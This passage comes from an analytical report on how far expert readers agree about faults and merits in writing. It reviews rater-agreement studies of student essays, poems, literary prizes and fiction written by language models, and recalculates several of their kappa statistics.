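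Chakrabarty and colleagues put the scores on a common scale before comparing them with the edits. Paragraphs that scored 2 averaged about ten edits, and those that scored 10 averaged between two and three. Still, the correlation between the score and the amount of rewriting was only −0.31. Clichés and awkward phrases became rarer as scores rose, but the writers corrected unnecessary exposition about as often in paragraphs they liked as in those they disliked. They evidently fixed some flaws that barely lowered their opinion of a paragraph.

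The copy-editors also differed in which faults led them to call a text slop. The first tended to do so when a text was padded, irrelevant, inaccurate or biased. Padding was the only fault that reliably predicted the second editor's verdicts. No single fault predicted the third editor's verdicts, even though this editor marked the most faults.

Teachers also differ in how they weigh grammatical errors. In a survey published in 1988, Robert Connors and Andrea Lunsford counted the errors in a sample drawn from 20,000 college papers, and the errors that teachers had marked. Otte points out that the results are hard to interpret. Leaving spelling aside, three of the five most common errors were missing commas. A missing comma after an introductory phrase was the most frequent error and the second most frequently marked. This doesn't show that teachers think it serious, because they have more chances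 to mark a frequent error.

Connors and Lunsford wrote that teachers' ideas of a serious error "vary widely". They thought that a teacher's decision to mark an error depended on how annoying it was and how difficult it was to explain, and often on what the student needed. A teacher who leaves an error unmarked may therefore have forgiven it, put it off until a later draft, or missed it. Otte cites a 1981 study by Greenbaum and Taylor suggesting that teachers often fail to identify errors. The survey's totals depend on both which errors teachers noticed and which they chose to mark, and they do not measure how often two teachers would mark the same error in the same paper.

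### Condemning the whole text

Before marking any spans, each copy-editor in the slop study said whether the text as a whole was slop. They said yes about a third of the time. The kappas for the three pairs of copy-editors were −0.12, 0.11 and 0.01. With only 55 texts, each kappa has a margin of error of about ±0.3, which rules out strong agreement but not modest agreement. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) quotes a different range for this study, −0.15 to 0.29, which covers only the news articles.

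The two editors whose marked text overlapped most (0.80) agreed least on whether a text was slop. Unmarked paragraphs may have inflated the overlap, but the two results are compatible even without that. Editors were more likely to call a text slop if it had more marked spans (a correlation of 0.63). But two editors can mark the same sentences and condemn different articles if one condemns articles for padding and the other for inaccuracy. The editors also gave their verdicts as first impressions, and they might have agreed more if they had reviewed their own marks before deciding.

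Comparing versions of a text is easier than judging one text alone. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked twelve of the LAMP writers to rank three versions of each of 200 paragraphs: the model's original, another writer's edit, and a model's edit. Three writers ranked each set without knowing where the versions came from. They put the writer's edit first 65% of the time and the original last 60%.

Agreement between the rankings, on a measure called Kendall's W, was 0.505. Complete agreement gives 1, but three people who rank at random score 0.33 on average. If $k$ people rank the same items, the average correlation between two of their rankings is

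$$\frac{kW - 1}{k - 1}$$

which here is about 0.26. The writers as a group clearly preferred paragraphs that another writer had cleaned up, but one writer's ranking was a poor guide to another's.

When a grade has consequences, experts may have other reasons to condemn the same texts. Otte taught remedial writing at the City University of New York, where two trained scorers graded each placement essay against a written description of every grade. Students took the test again at the end of the remedial course. According to Otte, scorers of these second attempts tended to forgive weak organization but failed essays that were full of errors. They could expect many appeals if they failed essays with few errors, and complaints from the students' next instructors if they passed essays with many. Two such scorers might well agree on which essays to fail, partly because a failing grade is easiest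 to defend when it is based on errors.

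## How far experts agree on excellence

The placement scorers in New York had a written description of every grade. For *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton instead had 53 people sort 300 papers by college freshmen into nine grades, using whatever standards they liked. No paper received fewer than five different grades, and 94% received at least seven.

### Five kinds of reader

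Grades from 53 readers will spread widely even if the readers partly agree. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31. If each reader's grades followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, the grades for a single paper would have a standard deviation of about 1.7 at that correlation. Two readers would typically be about two grades apart, and the highest and lowest of the 53 grades would be seven or eight apart. The average of all 53 grades would still have a reliability of about 0.96.

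Of these readers, only the college English teachers and the writers and editors were experts in the sense used here; the rest were social scientists, natural scientists, lawyers and business executives. Readers in each field agreed slightly more with the English teachers than with others in their own field. This may simply be because the English teachers graded more consistently, since erratic grading lowers a reader's correlation with everyone.

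More than half of the variation in grades came from random error or from the preferences of individual readers. To explain the rest, Diederich and colleagues used factor analysis, which looks for groups of readers whose grades rise and fall together. They found five groups and named them after what seemed to matter most to each: ideas, form, flavor (roughly, the writer's personal style), mechanics, and wording. No group dominated, and even the most common emphasis was clear in the grades of only sixteen readers.

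Readers differed over flaws as well as over merits such as ideas and flavor. Mechanics is largely a matter of errors in usage, punctuation and spelling, and a separate group for it could form only because some readers gave these errors more weight than others did. They disagreed about how much a wrong comma should count, as the writers and copy-editors did in the later studies of machine prose, though they may well have agreed on which commas were wrong.

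The five groups had different emphases, but they also seem to have shared an overall sense of which papers were better. A table near the back of the 1961 report shows how the factors correlate with one another, and a single general factor accounts for those correlations. In their annotated history of essay scoring, *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985*, Haswell and Elliot (2019) regard this sign of agreement as the study's main result.

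Some writing scholars, including Richard Haswell, have objected to reducing readers' judgments to five headings. Haswell later partly defended Diederich in a review essay, *Paul B. Diederich?* (2014). He explains that Diederich built a grading scale from the five factors, which was supposed to give teachers a "common vocabulary" for resolving their differences, and that other people turned it into a device for passing and failing students.

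The study is good evidence that readers disagree about overall merit. It does not test whether they disagree more about the best papers than about the worst, because neither the 1961 summary nor Haswell and Elliot's account reports that comparison.

Agreement can be much higher than 0.31 even when errors are rare. Ellen Nold and Sarah Freedman had teachers score two timed essays by each of 22 first-year students at Stanford. They left spelling and mechanics out of their analysis because the students made so few mistakes in them. According to Haswell and Elliot, the teachers' scores still correlated at 0.85. The teachers must have agreed about something other than language errors, though it may not have been excellence. Essay length was the best single predictor of a score, explaining 20% of the variation.

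Two readers can also give a high score for different reasons. Albert Myers, Carolyn McConville and William Coffman analyzed essays from a national test in 1963 and suggested that the high-scoring ones combined many good qualities, such as organization and command of the language, that the low-scoring ones lacked. If so, readers of a strong essay have more qualities to choose from when they explain their grade. This would support the reasons version of the claim but not the ranking version. However, the researchers were interpreting the scores and did not compare readers' explanations.

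### Judging without criteria

Stephen Wiseman, who ran a school examination in Devon in the 1940s, had often found that when he marked essays by adding up points for separate qualities, the "obvious 'best' essay" did not rank first. He assumed that the best essay was obvious to other people too. Psychologists who study creativity have tested a similar assumption with the consensual assessment technique, which Teresa Amabile introduced in the early 1980s.

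In this technique, people all produce the same kind of work, such as a poem or a collage, and experts in that field rate every piece for creativity. The experts work alone, without a rubric or training, and compare the pieces with one another instead of with an ideal. They don't have to explain their ratings. The researchers use the average rating as the measure of creativity, on the grounds that nobody is better placed to judge than the experts. Under that definition the panel as a whole can't be wrong, so the method can show that experts agree but not that they are right.

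Panels of this kind usually reach reliabilities above 0.70 and sometimes above 0.90, but those figures are for the panel's average rating, so individual experts can still disagree about merit. In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) provide numbers that can be used to separate the reliability of the average from the agreement between individual experts. They gave 205 college students ten minutes to write a three-line poem about science fiction. Ten published poets and 106 other students then rated the poems from 1 to 6.

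The poets agreed with each other more than the students did. The pooling formula gives an average correlation between two judges of about 0.33 for the poets and 0.12 for the students. The student panel had a higher reliability, 0.94 against 0.83, only because it had 106 judges rather than ten. The reliability of a panel of ten students would be 0.58. Two published poets agreed about as well as two of Diederich's readers, or two referees of a scientific paper.

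The poets and the students also had different standards. Their average ratings correlated at only 0.22. Correcting for the unreliability of both panels raises this to about 0.24, so random error explains very little of their disagreement. The students appear to have been more generous, with a mean rating of 4.47 against the poets' 3.09. However, the published figures give one poem a student average of 6.88 on a scale that only went up to 6, so the students' data contain a mistake.

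The poets' averages ran from 1.25 for the weakest poem to 5.21 for the strongest. Nearly all of the poets must have given the weakest poem the lowest mark. The 5.21 could mean that most of them gave the strongest poem a 5, or that some gave it a 6 and others a 4. So the poets agreed about the worst poem but may have disagreed about the best. This only slightly supports the ranking version, because it concerns one poem at each end, and poems that students wrote in ten minutes were always more likely to earn a 1 than a 6.

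In contrast, *Evaluating digital poetry* (2016) used the same technique on computer-generated poems and found that judges broadly agreed on both the best and the worst. Agreement will usually look stronger at the ends of a list of averages than in the middle, because a poem reaches either end only if most judges put it there. But this effect applies to both ends, and the judges' agreement about the best poems is still evidence against the view that experts agree only on the worst.

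Creativity is also only one part of excellence. A judge asked to rate creativity might give a 5 to a poem that is original but clumsy. The poets' correlation of 0.33 might therefore have been higher or lower if they had rated the poems for quality.

### Critics and prizes

Student poems and placement essays contain little that anyone would call great. Professional critics judge better writing, but the evidence on how far they agree is much weaker.

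The readers in the most famous experiment were mostly undergraduates studying English, and none were professionals. In *Practical Criticism* (1929), the Cambridge critic I. A. Richards described giving them poems without the poets' names and collecting their written comments. On the whole, they commented more favorably on a poem by G. A. Studdert Kennedy, an army chaplain who wrote popular verse, than on poems by John Donne, Gerard Manley Hopkins and D. H. Lawrence. They agreed most in rejecting a poem by Longfellow.

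That last result fits the claim, but much of the disagreement had little to do with differing tastes in excellence. Richards found that many readers had not understood what the poems said, and a reader who misses the plain sense of a Donne sonnet is in effect judging a different poem from a reader who follows it. Others disagreed about whether a poem had a flaw. In Lawrence's "Piano", a woman's singing takes a man back to childhood. Many readers dismissed the poem as sentimental, which is a fault by anyone's standards, while others thought that it dealt honestly with a sentimental moment.

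Literary prizes involve real experts and far better books. In 1974 the three members of the Pulitzer fiction jury, all critics, unanimously recommended Thomas Pynchon's *Gravity's Rainbow*. The Pulitzer board, mostly newspaper editors and publishers, rejected it. Some members called it overwritten and obscene, and nobody received the fiction prize that year. The literary experts had agreed on the merit of a very difficult novel, and the objections to its faults came from people outside the field. The 2019 Booker Prize judges, by contrast, could not choose between Margaret Atwood and Bernardine Evaristo, and split the prize between them although the rules forbade it.

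Both decisions are well known because they were unusual, so they are weak evidence of how often juries split. Jurors normally discuss the books before they vote, and then announce a single winner. Measuring their agreement would require the separate rankings they made before the discussion. Even then, they would agree less about a shortlist because the books on it differ less in quality, an effect called range restriction. The two Booker winners may have divided the judges because both were so good.

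Book reviewers publish separate verdicts, but the verdicts are hard to compare. Editors often choose a reviewer with a particular book in mind, and later reviewers may have read earlier reviews. Two favorable reviews of a novel are weaker evidence of agreement if both critics already admired the novelist. Low agreement could be just as misleading if editors had chosen reviewers who were likely to disagree.

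### Stories by language models

Two recent studies of machine-written fiction measured agreement more directly and got very different results. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) had seven undergraduates compare 60 pairs of stories, each about 500 words long. The stories in each pair were written from the same prompt by two related models, such as GPT-5 and GPT-4o. The readers chose the better story overall and on each of five qualities: authenticity, empathy, engagement, the power to provoke emotion, and narrative complexity.

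The researchers call these readers "semi-expert" and chose them from 70 applicants in English and psychology for their command of English and their experience of reviewing short stories. One was a professional reader, but the group as a whole does not meet this report's definition of an expert.

Any two readers made the same overall choice 51.9% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Chance-corrected agreement (alpha) was 0.04 for the overall choice and averaged 0.08 across the five qualities. Among the qualities, it was highest for empathy (0.19) and lowest for narrative complexity (0.02). All seven readers preferred the same story in only three of the 60 pairs, compared with about one expected by chance.

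Some of the readers' comments show what they disagreed about. In one prompt, a girl visits a minor god's humble shrine every year until she dies of old age. The readers split four to three over the two stories written for it. One preferred the first because it was "straightforward in depicting the stages of life", and another preferred the second because it went deeper into the god's character. In another pair, two readers noticed the same weakness in the first story. One wrote that it was "like a prologue" and the other that it felt like "the setup to the story that should be present". The reader who compared it to a prologue still chose it, having found the second story "very nonsensical". The other reader thought the second story was "very cute".

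This example fits the marking version of the claim, since two people see the same fault and differ over everything else. But it is only one of the pairs that the researchers chose to illustrate different standards. When the readers were unanimous, they mentioned both strengths and weaknesses. In one pair, they praised the winner for its imagery and dialogue and complained that the loser took too long to reach the point.

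Low agreement can come from settled differences in taste or from careless guessing, and the researchers argue that it comes from taste. For six of the seven readers, the overall choice matched the choice on at least one of the five qualities well beyond chance (kappa between 0.47 and 0.83). This is weak evidence by itself, because a reader who picks a story on a whim may then tick it for empathy and engagement too, and so look consistent. The readers' choices between models are better evidence. One reader chose the story by the newer "reasoning" model in 48 of 60 pairs (80%), which guessing would almost never produce. Another chose it only 37% of the time, so these two, at least, seem to have wanted different things from a story.

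Agreement also depends on how much the stories vary in quality. In an earlier study of the same five qualities, five readers rated 97 stories, some by people and many by much weaker models. A single reader's reliability averaged 0.24, compared with 0.08 for the undergraduates. The stories in the earlier study varied more in quality, and its readers also used a five-point scale, which records more information than a forced choice between two stories.

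*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* reports far better agreement. The 28 expert judges were young writers, 27 with a completed or current MFA and one with a PhD in English, and most had published fiction in literary magazines. They also wrote the human excerpts, which were 200 to 450 words long and imitated acclaimed authors such as Marilynne Robinson. Language models wrote excerpts from the same instructions. Three experts and five lay judges then compared each human excerpt with a machine excerpt on the same content, without knowing which was which, and nobody judged their own work.

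The experts' kappa for writing quality was between 0.41 and 0.67, which would mean that two experts agreed on roughly 70 to 84% of pairs if each side won about half the comparisons. The lay judges' kappa was only 0.07 to 0.22, similar to that of the undergraduates in the psychological-depth study. Range restriction cannot explain the difference between experts and lay judges, because both groups read the same excerpts. The poets and students who rated the science-fiction poems also read the same texts, so it cannot explain their difference either. In both cases experts agreed with each other far more than other readers did, which would be odd if judgments of merit were purely personal taste.

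The experts also judged which excerpt was closer in style to the original author, with the author's own passage for comparison. Their agreement (kappa of 0.54 to 0.58) was not noticeably higher than it was on quality, which they judged by their own standards alone.

It is less clear that the experts were agreeing about excellence. When the models worked from instructions and sample passages alone, the experts preferred the human version in 82.7% of pairs. Machine prose of this sort tends to contain the clichés and awkward phrases that editors mark, and the experts may have agreed mainly on which excerpt had more of them. The researchers then trained, or fine-tuned, a model on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, which probably removed many of these faults. The experts now preferred the machine version in 62.2% of pairs. Agreement in this second set would be a better test of agreement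 about excellence, because faults were less likely to decide the choice. But the researchers report the kappas as a range covering both sets, so we can't tell whether agreement fell.

The experts' explanations don't settle how far they agree on excellence either. In one pair of excerpts imitating the French writer Annie Ernaux, two experts agreed about a flaw, both objecting that an excerpt explained too much. In another pair, imitating Cheryl Strayed, two experts agreed about a particular detail, both describing the image of an enamel-blue flowerpot as crucial to their choice. The researchers picked these examples to show that experts often reason alike, and did not count how often each kind of agreement occurred.

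After learning that they had chosen machine-written excerpts, one of the experts worried about having looked "primarily for just readability" and passed over something more unusual. Writers with the same training may share that habit. If so, their high kappa is weak evidence that they could recognize great writing.

The excerpts were also short, and the two in each pair had the same content. The experts never had to decide whether a plot was worth following or whether a novel's ending justified its length, and critics may disagree more about such things than about sentences. They also didn't score faults and merits separately, unlike the experts who applied a set of creative-writing tests to stories from *The New Yorker*.

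## Studies in which the same experts judged faults and merits

Four studies of writing come close to a fair test of whether experts agree more about faults than about merits, because the same people judged both in the same texts. None gives good evidence that they do, and one appears at first to show the opposite.

### Fourteen questions about a short story

*Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, a set of 14 yes/no questions about a short story. Eight writers and writing teachers proposed 126 ways to judge a story's creativity, and the researchers merged these into the 14 questions. Some questions are mainly about faults, such as whether the story contains clichés, ends abruptly, or has characters who are there only to serve the plot. Others are about merits, such as whether an average reader would get an original idea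 from the story and whether it has a subtext.

Ten other experts then answered the questions. Four taught creative writing at universities, two were literary agents and four were writers with MFAs. They read 48 stories in 12 groups of four. Each group had one story from *The New Yorker* and three by the language models GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. The models wrote from a one-sentence summary of the *New Yorker* story's plot and expanded their drafts to about that story's length. Three experts read each group without knowing where the stories came from, and gave a reason for every answer.

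Two-way verdicts cannot by themselves show whether experts agree more about faults or about merits, so the questions about each need to be compared. Kappa averaged 0.41 across the 14 questions. It was lowest (0.27) for coherence and for the balance between dramatized scenes and summary, and highest (0.66) for originality of theme and for subtext, which the researchers call rhetorical complexity. For clichés it was 0.40. If six of the questions are counted as being about faults (clichés, coherence, pacing, scene and summary, endings, and characters), their average kappa is 0.35, compared with 0.45 for the other eight.

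This is evidence against the claim, although the sorting is debatable. The coherence question is whether the parts of the story form a "unified, engaging, and satisfying whole", so an expert could answer "no" for a perfectly logical story that was dull. The question about clichés has a similar problem, because it covers ideas as well as phrases. One expert wrote that a story by Claude avoided overused expressions but had hackneyed themes.

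Sharing a criterion did not guarantee agreement about how to apply it. Six of the eight people who helped devise the test had suggested judging how well the characters were developed, and only one had suggested judging the ending. Yet the ten experts agreed more about endings (0.48) than about characters (0.31).

### What the mixture of stories explains

The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests on average, Claude's 30.0%, GPT-4's 27.9% and GPT-3.5's 8.7%. With gaps this large, experts could reach a respectable kappa just by recognizing which stories were professionally written.

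The published pass rates make it possible to estimate how much agreement the gaps would produce by themselves. Suppose the experts could tell the four sources apart but saw no difference between stories from the same source, and passed each story at random at its source's rate. Kappa would then be

$$\kappa_{\text{source}} = \frac{\text{variance of the four pass rates}}{\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})}$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average pass rate. On subtext, the rates were 3%, 11%, 6% and 89%, which average 27%. Their variance is 0.128, and dividing by 0.27 × 0.73 gives 0.65. The last column of the table applies this calculation, which is not in the paper, to half of the questions.

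| Question | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 | *New Yorker* | Reported kappa | Kappa from source alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 22% | 33% | 56% | 92% | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Scene and summary | 8% | 50% | 58% | 92% | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Freedom from clichés | 3% | 44% | 19% | 92% | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Ending | 8% | 19% | 33% | 92% | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Characters | 8% | 17% | 17% | 61% | 0.31 | 0.23 |
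| Subtext | 3% | 11% | 6% | 89% | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Original theme | 0% | 19% | 11% | 75% | 0.66 | 0.43 |

Across all 14 questions, the source alone would give an average kappa of 0.40, close to the reported 0.41. It would also produce about two thirds of the difference between faults and merits, with averages of 0.36 for faults and 0.42 for merits. Experts agreed about subtext because the models' stories almost never had any, and they agreed less about coherence because only some of the models' stories were coherent. The high agreement on subtext is therefore weak evidence that experts share a sense of what good subtext is.

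Originality of theme is the main exception. Two experts disagreed about 13% of the time, compared with the 22% expected if they had known only each story's source, which gives a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.40 among stories from the same source. The experts may really have agreed about which themes were original, which would count against the claim. But this is the most extreme of 14 results and is based on only 48 stories, so luck may explain part of it.

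The experts' total scores show the same pattern. When Chakrabarty and colleagues counted how many tests each story passed, two experts' totals correlated at 0.69, which they describe as strong agreement. *New Yorker* stories passed an average of 11.9 tests, and GPT-3.5 stories passed 1.2. The differences between the four sources alone would produce a correlation of 0.69 if an expert's totals for stories from the same source had a standard deviation of about 2.7.

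Measuring agreement on the *New Yorker* stories alone would be a much better test. It would show whether experts agree on which published stories are more original, and whether that agreement is higher or lower than their agreement on which ones have abrupt endings. The paper's main results give one kappa per question for the whole pool and no separate figure for these 12 stories.

Even that figure would be uninformative for many of the questions. The experts gave the *New Yorker* stories 36 verdicts on coherence, and only three were "no". Kappa would be 1 if all three were about the same story and −0.09 if each was about a different one. The experts were more divided about the stories' characters, form, range of perspectives and themes, where between 61% and 75% of the verdicts were "yes". Answers to those questions could show real agreement or disagreement about accomplished fiction, though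 with only a dozen stories the margin of error would still be wide.

The experts also ranked the four stories in each group, which directly tests the ranking version of the claim. They put the *New Yorker* story first 89% of the time and the GPT-3.5 story last about two thirds of the time. Two experts would therefore choose the same best story roughly 80% of the time and the same worst story only about half the time. This is the reverse of what the ranking version predicts, but the researchers' choice of stories probably explains it. Each group had one professional story and three by early language models, so the best was easy to identify. Three *New Yorker* stories and one by GPT-3.5 might well have produced the opposite result.

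The 2,016 written explanations could be used to test the reasons version. The researchers had GPT-4 sort them into common themes, which they checked by hand. Experts criticized some endings as abrupt or moralistic, for example, and praised others as surprising but inevitable. The researchers did not count how often two experts gave the same reason for the same verdict, so their analysis cannot show whether reasons for failing a story were more alike than reasons for passing one.

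### Marking expressions in a passage

*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test of the marking version. Twenty-six professional writers, recruited mostly through MFA programmes, read 100 passages of about 400 words, half from *New Yorker* stories and half from OLMo, a family of open language models. The researchers split each passage into short expressions at the punctuation and highlighted about half of them. Three writers judged whether each highlighted expression made sense by itself, fit its context, and was novel.

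An expression has a fault if it does not fit its context, for example because it contradicts the previous sentence or sounds awkward. Novelty is closer to a merit. The instructions defined a novel expression as one that is unusual, surprising or original in the passage, and the writers had to justify each expression they called novel. They also said that about 95% of these expressions fit their context, so they were not simply marking strange phrases.

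One writer judged "Knowing that he wouldn't" creative and admired its "blunt honesty" about a character's mind. Another writer objected to the word choice, punctuation and structure of "the child who was at once a present fundamental fact but", also from a *New Yorker* story. Because the researchers had already chosen the expressions, the writers didn't have to decide where a fault or a merit began and ended.

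Saakyan and colleagues report a free-marginal kappa of 0.78 for novelty and 0.72 for fit, averaged over ten batches of passages, so measured agreement was slightly higher for the merit than for the fault. The researchers chose this measure because the writers called only 7% of the expressions novel and said that only 9% didn't fit. Such rare answers inflate both figures, because free-marginal kappa is calculated as if random marks would split evenly.

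If two people mark a share $p$ of the expressions at random, they give different answers with probability $2p(1-p)$, and their free-marginal kappa is

$$1 - 4p(1-p)$$

This is 0.74 for $p$ = 0.07 and 0.67 for $p$ = 0.09. Most of the apparent agreement comes from expressions that nobody had any reason to mark. The rows below the reported figures are calculations from the published rates, not results from the paper.

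| | Novel | Doesn't fit its context |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ratings | 7% | 9% |
| Reported free-marginal kappa | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Free-marginal kappa from random marking | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Chance that a second writer makes the same mark | 21% | 22% |
| Agreement corrected for the actual rates | 0.16 | 0.15 |

When one writer objected to an expression, another objected to it only about a fifth of the time, and the same was true of admiration. Both rates are higher than the 7% and 9% expected by chance, but neither is much evidence of a shared standard. Most marks came from one writer with no support from the other two. For the 427 expressions that at least one writer called novel, the average number who did so was about 1.2. For the 535 that at least one writer thought didn't fit, it was about 1.3.

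The near tie between 0.16 and 0.15 depends on rates rounded to whole percentages, and rounding could move either figure by about 0.05. In the full set of 8,618 ratings, which includes a later batch of passages by GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, the share of expressions that didn't fit is 8%. Random marking at that rate gives a free-marginal kappa of 0.71, which leaves corrected agreement of only 0.05 about faults. But the reported kappas exclude the later batch, so 9% is the better rate. Neither calculation supports the marking version of the claim, under which agreement about faults should be clearly higher.

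The writers differed more in how readily they found fault than in how readily they admired. The researchers' statistical models give each writer a personal threshold, and the variance of these thresholds is 2.00 for fit and 0.53 for creativity (which requires an expression to be novel, make sense and fit its context). The odds of objecting to a given expression are about 17 times as high for a writer one standard deviation stricter than average as for one equally far on the lenient side. For creativity, the odds that a generous writer will call an expression creative are only about four times those for a sparing writer.

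A proponent of the claim could argue that the writers may have noticed the same awkwardness and disagreed only about whether it was bad enough to mark, in which case their marks would understate how much they agree. A study could check this by asking writers to rank expressions from most to least awkward, which would remove the effect of personal thresholds. But an editor also has to decide whether a phrase is bad enough to change, and these writers differed a great deal on that decision.

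### Grading essays and proposals by trait

Teachers often give separate marks for grammar, organization and argument. If experts agree more about faults, two graders' marks should be closer for grammar than for how persuasive an essay is.

In *ICLE++* (Li and Ng, 2024), two graders scored each of 1,006 persuasive essays by university students learning English. They gave each essay 1 to 4 points, in half-point steps, for each of ten traits and then for overall quality. All six graders in the study were undergraduates. A writing instructor had trained a larger group of applicants, and the researchers hired those whose practice scores were closest to the expected ones. The graders were experts only in that they were trained to grade, and selecting them this way will have raised their agreement on every trait.

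Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.641 for technical quality, which covers grammar, spelling and punctuation, and 0.655 for persuasiveness. The graders gave the same score to 52% of the essays on both traits, and differed by more than half a point on about 10%. Alpha ranged from 0.602 for coherence to 0.668 for cohesion, the use of suitable linking words and phrases. With about a thousand essays, each alpha has a margin of error of roughly ±0.04, so there is little reason to think that any of these traits is much easier to agree on than another.

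Coherence also had one of the two lowest kappas in the Torrance test. Li and Ng suggest that judging coherence depends on the reader's interpretation, whereas it is easier to see whether an essay has connecting words or a conventional structure. They distinguish obvious features from less obvious ones. Obvious features can be faults, such as a missing conclusion, or merits, such as a good joke, and less obvious features can also be either.

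Some disagreements were about whether something was a fault. The two scores for thesis clarity differed by more than half a point on 21% of the essays, the highest proportion for any trait. The graders later explained that they had disagreed about essays that made their thesis obvious without stating it. Some had treated the missing statement as a flaw. They eventually adopted a rule that a clear implicit thesis should get a high score.

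The graders agreed more about overall quality (0.755) than about any single trait, possibly because an overall score averages out small disagreements about the traits. The copy-editors in the slop study showed the opposite pattern. The graded essays are a poor test of agreement about excellence, though, because only 19 received the top score for overall quality and only 16 for persuasiveness.

*Exposía* (Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues, 2026) examines how instructors graded research proposals by computer-science students at a German university. Two instructors scored each of 55 drafts on 36 criteria, ranging from the number of pages to the soundness of the methodology. The researchers conclude that agreement was lowest for content. Raw agreement, with partial credit for near misses, was 0.85 for language and 0.62 for methodology. This seems to support the claim that experts agree more about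 faults than about merits, since the language criteria are mainly about errors and lapses in structure.

Alpha was lower for language (0.10) than for methodology (0.18), the reverse of the order for raw agreement. The language criteria had three possible scores, and instructors rarely gave the lowest, so even random scores would usually be equal or adjacent. The methodology criteria had two scores, which the instructors used much more evenly. Drawing scores at random from the published distributions would give raw agreement of about 0.82 for language and 0.54 for methodology. The instructors' agreement exceeded these chance levels by about 0.03 for language and 0.08 for methodology, so the large difference in raw agreement comes mostly from the scales.

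Agreement was low on nearly everything, with an average alpha of 0.20. One reason is that the two sets of grades had different purposes. During the course, most of the graders were student assistants, and the researchers told them to give students the benefit of the doubt because the grades counted. Most of the second set came from more senior staff, who had no such instruction. Graders even disagreed on the apparently factual check for the student's name and date, entirely because one grader misunderstood it.

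Two instructors identified the same fault in a proposal about cancer research but scored it differently. The draft had no clear research question, and both instructors criticized this omission, but one gave it one point out of two for the criterion and the other gave it none. Their comments are what the reasons version predicts, but this is only one example, and there is no comparable one for a merit.

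Instructors could also add points for exceptional strengths and subtract points for serious problems that the other criteria missed. Alpha was 0.67 for the added points and −0.02 for the penalties. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because instructors used each option in only about three of 110 ratings. The published figures imply that both instructors gave extra credit to one proposal, one instructor gave it to a second, and no two instructors penalized the same proposal, so the higher agreement on strengths comes from a single proposal.

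### The figures side by side

The table pairs a fault with a merit from each study. Figures can be compared within a row but not between studies, because the studies use different texts, scales and measures.

| Study | Fault | Agreement | Merit | Agreement | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | Incoherence | 0.27 | Subtext | 0.66 | Source alone gives 0.28 and 0.65 |
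| Chakrabarty and colleagues | Clichés | 0.40 | Original theme | 0.66 | Source alone gives 0.47 and 0.43 |
| Saakyan and colleagues | Doesn't fit its context | 0.15 | Novelty | 0.16 | Recalculated from rounded rates |
| Li and Ng | Technical errors | 0.64 | Persuasiveness | 0.66 | Very few outstanding essays |
| Zyska and colleagues | Weak language | 0.10 | Sound methodology | 0.18 | Only 55 drafts |
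| Zyska and colleagues | Other serious problems | −0.02 | Exceptional strengths | 0.67 | About three ratings each |

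## Explanations for agreeing on faults and differing over merits

The fairest comparisons found no clear difference between agreement on faults and agreement on merits, so the difference that the usual explanations address may not exist. They are still worth testing, because each predicts a difference with some texts and some judges but not others. Several of them, when fully worked out, predict as much disagreement about faults as about merits.

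### Shared minimum, private weights

Perhaps experts give a text roughly the same score for each quality and all prefer more of each quality to less, but weight the qualities differently. Suppose they score three texts for ideas and style, and each expert takes a weighted average of the two scores.

| Text | Ideas | Style | Total if ideas count for 70% | Total if style counts for 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
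| A | 9 | 5 | 7.8 | 6.2 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 6.2 | 7.8 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If $w$ is the weight on ideas, A's total is $5 + 4w$ and B's is $9 - 4w$, so A beats B whenever $w$ is more than a half. C's total is always 2, and the other two never fall below 5, so every expert puts C last. They disagree only about whether A or B is best.

But C comes last because it is worse than the others on both qualities, and everyone would likewise put a text with two 10s first. Experts can also disagree about weak texts. If E scores 1 for ideas and 4 for style, and F scores 4 for ideas and 1 for style, experts who disagree about A and B will also disagree about E and F. Different weights therefore cause an asymmetry only if weak texts tend to be weak in everything while strong texts are strong in different things.

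That extra premise is plausible. A beginner may have neither ideas nor style, while an accomplished writer may give up some clarity for complexity. Selection has a similar effect. An editor who accepts any story with a high enough total score will take some for their ideas and others for their style, so accepted stories with better ideas may tend to have weaker style, even if submissions show no such pattern.

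The effect on agreement can be large. Suppose one expert puts three quarters of the weight on ideas and another puts three quarters on style. If both qualities vary equally and correlate at $\rho$, the experts' totals correlate at

$$\frac{3 + 5\rho}{5 + 3\rho}$$

This is 0.92 when $\rho$ is 0.7, but only 0.14 when $\rho$ is −0.5. Two people who agree closely about a pile of submissions would therefore hardly agree at all about a shortlist. Range restriction would lower their agreement on the shortlist further.

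Diederich and colleagues found five groups of readers, which is good evidence that readers weight qualities differently. The evidence that experts give each quality similar scores is weaker. If different weights caused most of the disagreement, experts would agree more about separate qualities than about the whole text. But the graders of English learners' essays agreed more about overall quality than about any single trait. The undergraduates who compared machine-written stories agreed barely more about the separate qualities than about the overall choice, so they already disagreed about the qualities before they had to weigh them.

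Another version adds a shared minimum, so that a text fails if any quality is too low. With a minimum of 3, everyone would reject both E and F, even if they disagreed about which was worse. But experts don't seem to share a minimum. The copy-editors in the slop study hardly agreed on which texts to condemn, and the writers who judged expressions in context differed greatly in how readily they objected.

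### What Hume and Longinus thought experts agree on

David Hume's 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste* seems to contain both halves of the claim. Hume thought it absurd to rank John Ogilby, a minor seventeenth-century poet and translator, as Milton's equal. But he also thought a reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being wrong at any age, because people choose favorite authors much as they choose friends.

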